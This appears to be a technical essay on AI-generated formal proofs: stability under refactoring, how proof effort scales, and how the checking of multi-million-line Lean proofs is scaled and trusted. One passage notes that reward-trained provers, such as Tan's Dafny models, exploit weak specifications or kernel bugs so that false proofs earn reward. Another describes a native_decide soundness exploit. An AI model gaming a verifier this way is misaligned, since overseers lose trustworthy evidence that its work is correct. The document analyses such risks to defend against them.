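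*How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (Mandiga and Li, 2026) measured how often a proof still works, unedited, after its program is refactored, meaning rewritten without changing its behaviour. Mandiga and Li applied five kinds of refactoring to 185 small Lean tasks from the Verina benchmark. This produced 458 variants, each proved in Lean to behave exactly like the original. The proofs they tested were the benchmark's human-written reference proofs and proofs from three open provers, one version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and two of Goedel-Prover-V2.

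| Refactoring | Variants in the benchmark | Human reference proofs that survived | AI proofs that survived (range over three provers) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give the result a temporary name before returning it | 180 | 100% | 100% |
| Move the whole body into a helper function | 178 | 2.2% | 10.0–25.0% |
| Swap two operands, such as a + b to b + a | 50 | 18.2% | 54.5–60.6% |
| Negate a condition and exchange its two branches | 32 | 66.7% | 87.5–100% |
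| Move one branch into a helper function | 18 | 18.2% | 20.0–25.0% |

On tasks where both sides had a proof, the AI proofs survived refactoring more often, by 16 to 20 percentage points. Some survived because they relied on Lean to check by computation that the two versions of the program are the same, without naming any definition that the refactoring had changed.

These results do not show that models write more durable proofs than people. The benchmark's makers wrote the reference proofs to check that their tasks were solvable, and 45 of the 46 begin by unfolding the function's definition, a step that no longer works once a helper function is added. Engineers who expect to maintain a proof for years write it differently. The matched comparison also covers only 21 to 25 tasks, all short and without recursion, and the three provers proved only 14% to 16% of the benchmark with five attempts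 each.

Most of the broken proofs were easy to fix. Mandiga and Li tried preset repairs that change one identifier in the script, and these fixed 51 of the 54 human proofs and 58 of the 85 AI proofs that had broken after a helper extraction. The other 27 AI proofs needed more than that, which suggests that AI proofs break less often but are harder to repair when they do. An average RAIN attempt cost 1.4 cents with a cheap model, so an agent could probably repair such breaks for very little.

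The seL4 access token was another kind of change, because it made some of the old invariants false. People had to find new ones before they could write new proofs. RefactorProof, Mandiga and Li's benchmark, contains no change of that kind, because every variant behaves exactly like the original. They say it measures how stable a proof is, not how much work it takes to maintain one. Astra's optimisations come closer, since each needed a new argument that the compiler still preserves meaning, but the theorem the compiler had to satisfy stayed the same.

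Proofs can also break when the program hasn't changed. Martens, Tosch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is truth futureproof?* that a mechanised proof is software and risks breaking as it ages, for example when a new release of the proof assistant changes how a tactic behaves. They say people write such proofs both to convince readers that a theorem holds and to explain why. If an agent edits a script until the kernel accepts it again, the proof can still convince readers, but it explains why the theorem holds only if a person can follow the script. That can get harder as scripts grow, and the Lean version of CompCert is already 2.6 times as long as the original.

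## Does proof effort grow faster than the thing being verified?

The CompCert port gives the cost of verifying one system at one size. The size exponent b in the cost model is above 1 if proof work grows faster than the system. Nobody has measured b for AI-written proofs of whole systems. The available evidence covers human-written proofs, agents that verified short programs for graphics chips, and the speed of the proof tools.

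### Operations times invariants

Proof work can grow with the square of the system's size when every operation has to preserve every invariant, as in seL4. Ten operations and ten invariants make 100 proof obligations, and twenty of each make 400.

Doubling the code quadruples the proof only if the number of invariants doubles too. Matichuk's doctoral thesis *Automation for Proof Engineering* (2018), from the group behind seL4, describes software proofs as checking n properties over k lines of code, which takes about n × k lines of proof. If n stays fixed, doubling the code only doubles the proof. CompCert is close to this case, because every optimisation has to satisfy the same theorem, so a new optimisation adds one more proof. In seL4, a new feature usually brings new data structures with their own invariants, which the old operations must also preserve.

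The number of properties to prove can also grow while the code stays much the same. According to Trustworthy Systems, the seL4 proof files grew from 200,000 lines in 2009 to around 500,000 in 2015 as developers added features and proofs. The added proofs include theorems about access control and the flow of information between programs.

Engineers avoid quadratic growth by arranging a system so that most pairs of operation and invariant need no separate proof. In separation logic, proving an operation correct on the memory it uses also guarantees that every fact about the rest of memory still holds afterwards. For example, an operation on the queue of waiting programs automatically preserves the invariants about page tables. If 20 operations and 20 invariants split evenly between two separate regions of memory, the number of pairs to prove falls from 400 to 200, with 10 × 10 in each region.

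Proofs about code that uses a module rely only on the module's specification, so they still hold when the module's code changes, as long as the specification stays the same. Layered refinement applies the same idea to levels of description. CompCert, for example, translates a program through a chain of intermediate languages, and the proof of each step involves only that step's source and target languages.

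microkerneldude's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a blog post by Gernot Heiser of the seL4 team, works out the saving. If verification cost grows with the square of specification size, splitting a system into k equal modules divides the cost by k, which is de Moura's argument about components in another form. Heiser calls this calculation vastly over-simplified. The specifications of the parts are almost certainly longer in total than the specification of the whole, and someone must prove that the parts together meet it.

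The modules also have to be fairly independent. If every module uses every other, ten modules have 90 such dependencies and twenty have 380, so the quadratic growth returns at the level of modules. The seL4 microkernel is an extreme example. Heiser describes a microkernel as what is left after removing the easy parts of an operating-system kernel, and says that almost everything in it depends on everything else. He also says that every supposedly similar but more modular system he has seen gave up some generality or performance. A low exponent is therefore partly a design choice, and it leaves users with a less general or slower system.

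### Fifteen thousand lemmas

The main measurement from the years when people wrote the proofs comes from Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*. They analysed 15,018 lemmas with about 215,000 lines of Isabelle proof, from four parts of the seL4 verification and two other projects. For each lemma they compared two numbers:

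- **Statement size:** how many different definitions the lemma needs, including the definitions that those definitions use.
- **Proof size:** how many lines it takes to state and prove the lemma, together with every lemma from the same project that it rests on.

For each project they then fitted the curve

proof size = α·x² + β·x + γ

where x is the statement size. R² is the share of the variation in proof size that the curve accounts for, from 0 to 1.

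The fit was poor for some projects because many lemmas mention large definitions that their proofs don't use. Matichuk's example is the statement "C or not C", where C is a complicated proposition whose definition involves 303 constants. Its raw size is 305, yet the proof is one step and works for any C. The team therefore calculated an idealised size, which leaves out definitions that the finished proof never uses and is 2 for this example.

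| Project | Lemmas | R², raw size | R², idealised size | α, idealised size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| seL4: invariants of the abstract specification | 2,790 | 0.845 | 0.937 | 0.043 |
| seL4: abstract to executable specification | 4,143 | 0.724 | 0.799 | 0.017 |
| seL4: access control | 724 | 0.735 | 0.889 | 0.006 |
| seL4: information flow | 1,665 | 0.154 | 0.730 | 0.008 |
| JinjaThreads, a model of a Java-like language with threads | 5,215 | 0.457 | 0.694 | 0.117 |
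| SATSolverVerification, a solver for logical formulas | 481 | 0.798 | 0.802 | 4.123 |

For the invariants of the abstract specification, the fitted curve predicts about 7,800 lines of proof for a statement of size 475 and about 34,900 for one of size 949. The project's main theorem, of size 949, took 32,214 lines. Earlier work by the same group found that person-weeks grow in proportion to lines of proof, so effort also appears to grow with the square of statement size.

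This is good evidence that proofs outgrew statements in these projects, but weaker evidence that b = 2. Estimating b also requires knowing how statement size grows with program size, and the study measured only statements, not code. Matichuk gives the extreme example of a 100,000-line program whose main function returns immediately. It looks hard to verify by any measure of its code, but verifying it is trivial.

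The study also assumed a quadratic curve, so a good fit shows that growth is faster than linear but can't distinguish an exponent of 2 from one of 1.7. With raw sizes, the information-flow curve bends slightly downward. The idealised size fits better partly because the team calculates it from the finished proof, so nobody can use it to predict proof effort in advance. The 15,018 lemmas are far from independent, because a lemma's proof size includes the proofs beneath it. The study has only six projects, four of them parts of seL4.

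### Six verified systems

Heiser's post also compares whole systems. He wrote it to stop people from ranking verification projects by proof-to-code ratio. The specification of a sorting function can require only that the output is in order, or also that it contains the same numbers the same number of times. The code is identical in both cases, but the second proof is much longer. He gives these sizes, in thousands of lines:

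| System | Method | Code | Specification | Proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| seL4 | Interactive (Isabelle) | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 |
| CertiKOS | Interactive (Rocq) | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 |
| SeKVM | Interactive (Rocq) | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 |
| Ironclad | Automatic (Dafny) | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 |
| Unnamed system Y | Automatic (Verus) | 4.6 | 2.3 | 11 |
| Unnamed system X | Automatic (Verus) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 |

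The growth exponent between any two rows is the logarithm of the ratio of their proof sizes divided by the logarithm of the ratio of their code sizes. From SeKVM to seL4, the code grows 2.2-fold and the proof 6.9-fold, so the exponent is about 2.4. From system X to system Y, the code grows ninefold and the proof only 2.2-fold, so the exponent is about 0.4. Heiser suspects that small systems have a fixed overhead that hides any quadratic growth.

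The rows also differ in team, tools, strength of the theorem, and how people count lines of proof. The PROMISE paper reports nearly 200,000 lines for CertiKOS, twice the figure here. A comparison of six such systems can't measure b to within a factor of two.

### Agents verifying GPU kernels

Agents allow a cleaner measurement, because one model can attempt many programs in the same way and its effort can be counted in tokens. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026; not the Zhang group behind AutoReal-Prover) is the best example so far. It verifies GPU kernels, which are short programs that run on thousands of threads of a graphics chip at once and are unrelated to microkernels or the kernel of a proof assistant. AI models spend most of their computing time in GPU kernels, and agents increasingly write them.

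The specification is a reference version in PyTorch, the usual programming library for AI models, which a few lines can express. Before any GPU kernel arrives, the team formalises the reference and the chip's operations in Lean, and tests both. The proof then has three stages:

1. A fixed translator turns the GPU kernel into a Lean description, operation by operation. Lean then checks that, between one synchronisation point and the next, no thread writes to a location that another thread reads or writes, even if the clash would be harmless.
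2. An agent reorganises this description into loops and blocks, called segments, and proves that the new version behaves identically.
3. An agent proves, segment by segment, that the new version computes the same result as the PyTorch reference.

The proofs treat numbers as exact, so they don't cover rounding errors, which the team leaves to tests.

The benchmark has twelve single operations, such as multiplying two matrices, in each of three GPU languages (PTX, CUDA and HIP). It also has five combined operations in PTX. On the single operations in PTX, GLM 5.3 proved ten of twelve, GLM 5.3 Flash seven, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna three each. Opus 5.5 worked only on harder programs. It proved all five combined operations, while GLM 5.3 proved one.

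LARK also verified nine of ten production programs. It rejected the tenth because one thread read a value that another was writing. The program discarded that value, so its output was correct and no test could have caught the race. When the team planted 42 single errors in verified programs, LARK caught all of them.

Across 116 runs in PTX and CUDA, longer programs tended to cost more (rank correlation 0.61) but hardly took more attempts (0.17). Each attempt on a long program cost more, mostly because the model reread a longer conversation. Zhang and colleagues plotted tokens against program length on logarithmic axes for the three models with at least ten successful proofs. A slope of 1 on such a plot means that tokens grow in proportion to program length. The slopes were 1.03 for GLM 5.3, 0.90 for GLM 5.3 Flash and 0.99 for Opus 5.5.

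Taken literally, the lines imply that b is 1 and verification keeps pace. Zhang and colleagues don't claim this, and call the lines "a guide to the eye, not a fitted law". They do claim that automated verification keeps pace with generation, but by that they mean that agents can prove most of these programs without human help. They don't compare the cost of a proof with the cost of writing the program.

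The slopes are probably too low because they leave out failed runs. GLM 5.3 had a limit of $100 per program, so a long program that would cost $200 on average enters the data only when a run happens to finish for less than $100. GLM 5.3's five failed runs on single operations in PTX and CUDA each used between 549 and 753 million input tokens, while its successful runs averaged 280 million in CUDA and 315 million in PTX.

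Opus 5.5 is an exception because it proved all ten programs it tried, so its slope of 0.99 doesn't leave out any failures. But that slope is based on ten runs, and the programs are small. LARK's worked example, a matrix multiplication, has about 300 lines. A straight-line fit to programs of this size is weak evidence about a system of 30,000 lines, where thousands of obligations share definitions.

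In PTX and CUDA, all four models that tried failed on two of the twelve operations, batched matrix multiplication and a type of convolution. Zhang and colleagues traced both failures to the same step. LARK generates lemmas about single threads automatically, but the agent has to combine them into a statement about a group of 32 threads that repeatedly act together, through as many as 97 sub-phases. The theorems were true, but the models ran out of attempts or money.

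In HIP, the matrix program runs only one such group per block, which removes this step, and GLM 5.3 proved it. The team expects that generating the missing lemma automatically would make both proofs feasible. Opus 5.5 might also have proved the two programs, but the team didn't test it. Failures like these are threshold effects, and the slope doesn't include them because a proof that was never completed has no length or price to plot.

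LARK also includes a small test of modular proof. Zhang and colleagues had Opus 5.5 prove a program for attention, a central operation in language models, as a whole instead of in segments. This used 29% more input tokens (223 million against 173 million) because the agent kept re-proving the same loop body at different points. On two shorter programs, GLM 5.3 did better without segments. Segmenting therefore adds a fixed overhead that is worthwhile only on larger programs, as Heiser's argument would suggest, though the evidence comes from a single large program.

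### Long proofs

The most worrying result for agents on larger systems is that the Stepwise prover's success rate on seL4 falls from about 77% overall to about 20% on theorems with human proofs longer than ten lines. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the prover works. A small language model suggests 128 next steps for a proof state, and preset rules repair the ones that Isabelle rejects. Testing tools discard states that have a counterexample, and the search continues from the most promising of the rest. If the search fails, Isabelle's automatic prover, Sledgehammer, tries to finish the proof.

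Many of the theorems are easy, since Sledgehammer proves 40.3% of them without a language model. Stepwise proved 2,167 theorems, whose human proofs came to 6,235 lines, or 36.2% of all the lines in the test. Those human proofs averaged under three lines, while the human proofs of the roughly 625 theorems it failed to prove averaged about 17. Measured in lines of proof, which track human effort, almost two thirds of the work remained.

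This weakness would not raise b if larger systems mainly have more short lemmas, but it would if they also need longer proofs or if someone has to split the long ones by hand. People usually do the splitting, and proofs of invariants are the hardest to split.

Later agents seem to have closed much of the gap, though they were tested on different theorems. Stepwise used models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters with reasoning turned off, and its search algorithm controlled each step. *ProofCoder* (2026), a paper on another proof agent, notes that letting the model choose its own next move can substantially improve on such systems. Kan and colleagues went furthest in that direction by giving whole lemmas to a general coding agent, and Opus 4.7 wrote Iris proofs of more than 200 lines. But RAIN succeeded in only about half of its attempts at theorems with long proofs, so length still matters for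 at least some agents.

seL4 may also be harder than Iris for a model that hasn't trained on it. He and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 a seL4 theorem whose human proof has three steps. Both failed, even after several rounds of error messages, because they misused a tactic that the seL4 team wrote for its own proofs and cited lemmas that don't exist. Both models date from late 2025, and a current one with access to the files might do much better. The obvious test is to run such an agent on the 393 theorems in the Stepwise benchmark with proofs over ten lines.

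### Tools that slow down as programs grow

Proof effort can also grow because of the proof assistant itself. A verification-condition generator, like the one in Dafny, takes a program and its specification and produces the proof obligations. The advantage of running one inside Lean or Rocq is that the kernel checks its results. But the Lean developers conceded in June 2026 slides that generating these obligations inside proof assistants "has not scaled so far". Adam Chlipala's group had documented the problem in Rocq, and the Lean developers found it in Lean too.

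This question arose with Kraken, a Lean model of x64 processor instructions that developers want to use to verify low-level software. Andres Erbsen of Google reduced the scaling problem to a minimal challenge. A program reads a number b, copies it into a, and then repeats "add a to itself, subtract b" n times. The task is to prove that a ends up equal to the number read and that memory is unchanged. A person can see at once that this holds for any n, and proving it for a given n should take n nearly identical steps.

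With Lean's standard framework for tactics, the time grew faster than linearly in n. This can happen when the tool processes the whole accumulated description of the program's state at every step. If step i takes time proportional to i, then n steps take time proportional to n². Lean's developers wrote a new framework, SymM, that avoids copying shared parts of expressions and reuses earlier results. Its time on the challenge grew linearly up to n = 1,000.

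Velvet, a Dafny-style verifier built in Lean, was about three times slower than Dafny. After its developers moved it to SymM, it was faster on 24 of 27 benchmarks, though they call the results preliminary. Developers can remove this kind of growth because it is an engineering fault, whereas quadratic growth in the number of obligations comes from the design of the system being verified. The engineering fault still slows agents, because they run the tool on every attempt and wait for the answer. The time the kernel takes to check a finished proof is separate.

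### How wide the range is

The evidence is consistent with exponents from about 1 to about 2. LARK and the argument for modular design support the low end, while the seL4 measurements and Heiser's reasoning about global invariants support the high end. Most real software probably falls in between, since it has some shared state but much less than a microkernel. That is a guess, because nobody has measured the exponent for ordinary applications.

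How fast proof effort grows has a large effect on cost. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) puts the verification of seL4's roughly 10,000 lines of C at about 70,000 proof goals. At $12.60 a goal, the average for another agent on mathematical benchmarks, proving them would cost about $0.9 million. The paper's upper figure, for 140,000 goals, is $1.8 million. RAIN's 1.4 cents a try suggests that the price per goal may be far too high for routine software lemmas. But at the same $12.60 a goal, verifying a microkernel ten times larger would cost about $9 million if the number of goals grows linearly with code size and about $88 million if it grows quadratically.

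The exponent also determines how much a system can grow before AI's savings run out. If the price of code had stayed the same, the 15- to 140-fold saving estimated from the Iris library would last until a system had grown 15- to 140-fold at b = 2, or 225- to 19,600-fold at b = 1.5. Code has become cheaper too, so the actual margin is smaller.

The missing experiment would use one model and one method on systems of increasing size, say 1,000, 3,000, 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000 lines. It would need at least two such series, one growing a system with shared state, such as a microkernel that gains system calls, and the other growing a modular system, such as a compiler that gains optimisations. The theorems would have to be comparably strong throughout, and the total effort would have to include every failed attempt and every hour of human help.

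The wide range of sizes is essential. Over a tenfold increase in size, work grows about 16 times if the exponent is 1.2 and ten times if it is 1. The costs of identical CoCo-Prover runs had a standard deviation of a third of the mean, so one run at each size could easily miss that difference. Over a hundredfold increase, work grows about 250 times with the higher exponent and 100 times with the lower, which is much easier to detect. The port of CompCert cost an estimated $61,000 to $85,000 in tokens, which suggests that a well-funded laboratory could afford even the largest system, although it would probably pay more without a finished proof to copy.

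## Can proof checkers keep up with proofs of millions of lines, and be trusted?

AI lowers the cost of a proof only if a machine can still check the result and people have good reason to trust the check. Both conditions were tested in mathematics in 2026, when AI agents wrote several Lean proofs far longer than any that people had written. The longest mathematical proof of the year has about 17 million lines, compared with about 392,000 in the Lean port of CompCert.

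### Four very long proofs

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that in August 2026 a team of Claude agents turned a simplified version of his argument into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. The agents wrote the mathematics, and people occasionally set priorities. The run used about six billion output tokens from an internal model that Anthropic compares to Claude Fable 5.1.

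Anthropic does not say what the proof cost. A reader on Hacker News multiplied the six billion tokens by $50 per million, which he gave as the list price of Fable 5.1, and got about $300,000. The full bill at list price was probably higher, because the six billion tokens are all output and input is billed too. The reader thought his figure was too high because providers discount cached text, but that discount applies only to input. The output alone comes to about $10 for each of the 29,511 theorems in the final proof, a little more than the estimated cost per obligation in the CompCert port.

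The Stacks Project is an open reference work on algebra and geometry that mathematicians have been writing since 2005. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the start-up Axiom had its agents translate the project's roughly 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean, or roughly 2,100 lines per page.

The other two proofs contain new mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, according to UA.News' *Two organizations say they verified proof of Riemann hypothesis using Claude AI*. He published about 17 million lines of Lean and no conventional paper, because a printed proof would be too long for anyone to check, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely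 on machines to check new results* explains. OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations is much shorter, with hundreds of thousands of lines according to Lean's creator, de Moura, in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*.

### What a kernel does with a proof

In Lean, every expression has a type. The number 7 has the type "natural number". A statement such as a ≤ c is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. The library theorem that ≤ is transitive is then a function that takes a proof of a ≤ b and a proof of b ≤ c and returns a proof of a ≤ c.

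When a proof uses this function, the kernel looks up its type, works out the types of the two arguments, and checks that they match the types the function expects. It then compares the type of the result with the theorem. The kernel does this for every function application in the proof, and for ordinary proofs the work grows roughly in proportion to the proof's size.

Finding a proof takes far more work than checking it, because the prover has to search for the right functions to apply. If a proof has ten steps and each step has twenty plausible tactics, there are about 10 trillion possible scripts. The kernel has to check only the one the prover returns. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 generated up to 8,192 attempts per problem, but someone checking the result can ignore the failed ones.

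Some proofs take a lot of computation to check, though. The kernel also has to decide whether two expressions that look different are equal by definition, which it does by computing. For example, a proof that 1,000,003 is prime can be a single line that has the kernel run a function and compare the result with "true". The function tries every divisor up to the square root, which takes about a thousand divisions. For a 30-digit prime, the same one-line proof needs up to a million billion divisions, too many for the kernel to finish in practice.

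Definitions that build on one another cause a similar problem. Let d₁ stand for d₀ + d₀, d₂ for d₁ + d₁, and so on up to d₄₀. Written out in full, d₄₀ contains about a trillion copies of d₀. The kernel can compare d₄₀ with itself by matching the names, but to compare it with something slightly different, it has to choose which definitions to unfold, and a bad choice can make the check take hours instead of milliseconds. Most proofs never run into this, because kernels use rules of thumb to choose and store earlier results, but even a short proof can take a very long time to check.

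### Hours of checking for days of proving

The best figures on checking time come from the Fermat proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports a build time of 5 hours and 52 minutes from scratch on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 GiB of memory, or at most 563 core-hours. If a cloud provider charged five cents per core-hour, the build would cost about $28, about a ten-thousandth of the estimated cost of the output tokens. That time covers more than the kernel's check, because Lean also reruns every tactic to reconstruct the proofs.

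Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem by hand, compiled the files himself. He reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that this took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib. The proof has only five to six times as many lines as Mathlib, so Lean took three to four times as long per line. If compile time grew as a power of the number of lines, these two points would give an exponent of 1.7 to 1.9, which would be worrying for proofs ten times larger still.

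Size is probably not the main reason, however. Anthropic asked Claude to compare its proof with human-written Lean, and most of the faults Claude listed would slow down a proof of any length:

- About two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files repeat, word for word, a statement in another proof file. The agents declared one basic lemma again in more than 300 files.
- Generated preambles, which shield each proof from changes elsewhere, make up 31% of the bytes.
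- About 11,700 files set their own limits on computation, some at 2,000 times Lean's default and some with no limit at all. Mathlib has five such lines.

The agents had little reason to tidy a file once Lean had accepted it. Some cleanup would very likely make the theorem compile much faster, though nobody has tried it on this proof.

These proofs have become too large for ordinary computers. Users in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) reported building Mathlib in 20 to 25 minutes on Linux machines with 64 GB of memory. Convergent Research's *Lean FRO*, a profile of the non-profit founded in 2023 to develop Lean, lists infrastructure for "million-line proofs" among the organization's goals. By 2026, three proofs were more than ten million lines long. The Riemann proof was still manageable. TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* reports that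 dozens of people rebuilt the library without errors and obtained the same proof file. But *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) notes that one of the extra checks, a replay of the whole exported proof through Lean's standard kernel, was still running on 22 November, two days after the announcement.

The agents could not have waited six hours after every edit. They worked on Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof. Lean can then check a proof using only the statements of the theorems that the proof relies on, so each check stays small however large the project grows. Modular design reduces proof effort in the same way.

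A long proof also needs maintenance as its proof assistant changes. When Anthropic moved the Fermat proof from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files changed and 5,672 needed individual repair, even though the theorem stayed the same. A mathematician can avoid this work by never upgrading Lean, but a company whose verified program changes every month probably can't.

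### From "Lean accepts it" to "the proof is valid"

The last open statement in the Fermat project closed at 10 p.m. on 17 August, and the platform marked the theorem as proved. One of the Claude agents told the team that the honest description, for the moment, was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The re-check was needed because Prove2Me had checked each proof on the assumption that the theorems it used were true. If theorem A's proof used B, and B's proof used A, both would pass and neither would be proved. To rule out such circles, the team recompiled every file outside the platform and then built all of them as a single Lean project.

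The next thing to check is what the proof assumes. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and most of Mathlib uses three. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, one allows choosing an element from any nonempty collection, and one concerns grouping equivalent things together. A step marked "sorry" appears in the list as an extra axiom. Anthropic's build fails unless the final theorem depends on exactly the standard three.

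This list is a better test than a search through the files. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* finds no "sorry" in the ten main files of another Lean release, but several elsewhere in the repository. Those are harmless because they are in files prepared for a checking tool.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) shows what the axiom list can catch. It presents a proof of a few lines that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct. Researchers at Trail of Bits, a security company, found the bug behind it while using GPT-5.6 to experiment with code review. The bug was in a function that cuts a piece out of a string. For a one-byte piece at an extremely distant position, Lean's mathematical definition of the function gave the empty string, but the compiled machine code returned the whole string.

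To exploit this, the researchers evaluated the same expression in two ways. Lean's ordinary evaluator proved that the result was empty, while the native_decide tactic, which runs compiled code and takes its answer as true, proved that it wasn't. These results contradict each other, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

People use native_decide because the kernel is slow at large computations such as the primality check above. The tactic avoids the wait by adding Lean's compiler to the trusted base, which Lean records as an additional axiom. The false proof therefore showed four axioms instead of three, which would have warned anyone who looked at the list. About 90 minutes after the report, a Lean developer opened a fix for the part of the bug that affected memory safety. The mismatch between the definition and the compiled code took five days to close.

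An audit of the source files can still miss deliberate tampering, because a Lean file can run programs while it compiles, and these could interfere with the check. TASR reports that the reviewers tested an exported copy of the Riemann proof to rule this out. An export contains only the finished definitions, statements and proofs, with no code that could run.

After these steps, the main remaining risk is a bug in the kernel. The defence is to check the same proof with several kernels written separately in different programming languages, because two teams are unlikely to make the same mistake. Both the Riemann and the Fermat proofs went through nanoda, a kernel written in Rust, though Anthropic ran it with small patches for speed. TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean* reports that nanoda accepted 1,484,729 declarations for the Riemann proof. The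 Riemann library also passed lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean. According to the Lean FRO's timeline, a public benchmark of independent checkers opened in 2026, which should make weak ones easier to spot.

Real kernel bugs do occur. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions one from the summer of 2026 that briefly let through a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture claims that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. A single sentence in a news digest is weak evidence, but a bug like this would be more serious than the one in the string function, because the list of axioms would look normal and only a second kernel without the bug would reject the proof.

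Independent kernels matter more when AI writes the proofs. A person who writes a proof in good faith is unlikely to stumble on a kernel bug. But a model trained with the checker's verdict as its reward tries thousands of proofs per problem, and a false proof accepted because of a bug would earn the same reward as a real one. Tan's Dafny models learned to exploit weak specifications in this way. Running a second kernel takes little compute compared with producing the proof, so there is little reason to skip it.

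Separate kernels still share some risks. They implement the same logical rules, so a flaw in the rules would affect all of them. They also check whatever statement the file contains, even if it isn't the intended one.

### Is it the theorem anyone meant?

When the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the Riemann proof on 21 November, they confirmed that the formal statement of the hypothesis was right, the library compiled, the code proved that statement, and the proof was valid. A machine can check all of these except the first, which people have to judge.

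Checking that the formal statement matches the Riemann hypothesis was easy in this case. The hypothesis fits in one sentence: every zero of the zeta function, apart from the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. Mathlib already had a formal version, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes. That version was written before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to fit the proof. The same project used its definitions to prove a classical theorem by Dirichlet about prime numbers, which would probably have been impossible if a definition had been badly wrong.

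The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is easier still to check, since it needs only whole numbers, powers and addition. Anthropic used a tool called comparator, which confirmed that the theorem in the release matches one in a short reference file, and the build also derives Mathlib's version. Many of the agents' intermediate results are weaker than their names suggest. The files contain restricted versions of famous theorems by Ribet, Mazur and Wiles, and the documentation warns readers not to cite them as the general ones. The main argument works only for prime exponents of 17 and above, and an earlier formalisation by people covers the smaller ones. None of this weakens the final theorem, because the proof would have failed if a restricted version had been too weak or a prime had been missing.

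| Result | Lines of Lean | What people have to read to know what it proves | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | One line about whole numbers | Matches Mathlib's own statement |
| Riemann Hypothesis | 17 million | One sentence, and the definition of the zeta function | Lean FRO and Mathlib Initiative endorse it; the Clay Institute still lists the problem as unsolved |
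| Navier–Stokes | Hundreds of thousands | A statement about solutions of fluid equations | Passed outside checkers; mathematicians dispute whether it answers the original question |
| Stacks Project | 16 million | Its definitions and theorem statements, throughout | Accepted by Lean |

Members of the Lean community ran the Navier–Stokes proof through checkers they had built themselves, and it passed. The dispute is therefore about whether the formal statement matches the problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million, and a better kernel can't help resolve that.

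The Stacks Project is the most like software. A reader of the Fermat proof can ignore all its intermediate definitions, but the definitions and theorems of the Stacks Project are themselves the product. UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project* reports that Axiom wants AI agents to build new proofs on them. If a definition is subtly wrong, the kernel can still accept the theorems about it, as it would have accepted the empty statements in the CompCert port, and later users will inherit the error. Carina Hong, who runs Axiom, told TechCrunch that she wanted "the definitions to not fight with each other". The kernel would catch definitions that led to contradictory theorems, because it can't accept both theorems, but it would not catch a definition that is consistent with everything else and still differs from the one mathematicians use.

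### A proved program that crashed

Lean-zip, the Lean version of zlib with a proof that decompression undoes compression, shows what can still go wrong when a proof is valid and its statement is right. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an attempt to break lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of malformed inputs to see whether it crashes.

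The author removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent would not give up on code it believed to be correct, then had the agent test the library. The agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, for a total of 105,823,818 runs. It also wrote 48 exploit files modelled on known flaws in the ordinary zlib. It found no memory errors in the library's Lean code, but found two other bugs.

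The more serious one was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on for tasks such as allocating memory. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes, with the extra 24 for a header. Computers store such sizes as 64-bit numbers, which wrap round to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. A malicious ZIP file can list the size of its contents as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. Adding 24 then gives 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and then reads far more data into that space. A 156-byte file was enough to trigger the bug, which affected every version of Lean up to April 2026.

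The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads the headers of ZIP archives. The code passed the size listed in the header to the memory allocator without comparing it with the size of the file, so a tiny archive with a listed size of several exabytes crashed the program. The developers had proved no theorems about this part.

The theorem still holds despite both bugs, because it is only about two mathematical functions, compress and decompress. It doesn't cover archive headers. It doesn't cover the runtime either, because in Lean's logic an array is a list of bytes, with no memory addresses that could wrap round. The runtime was always part of the trusted base, like the linker instructions that crashed seL4. The author compares this to a 2011 study of compilers, which found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end and none in its verified optimisations.

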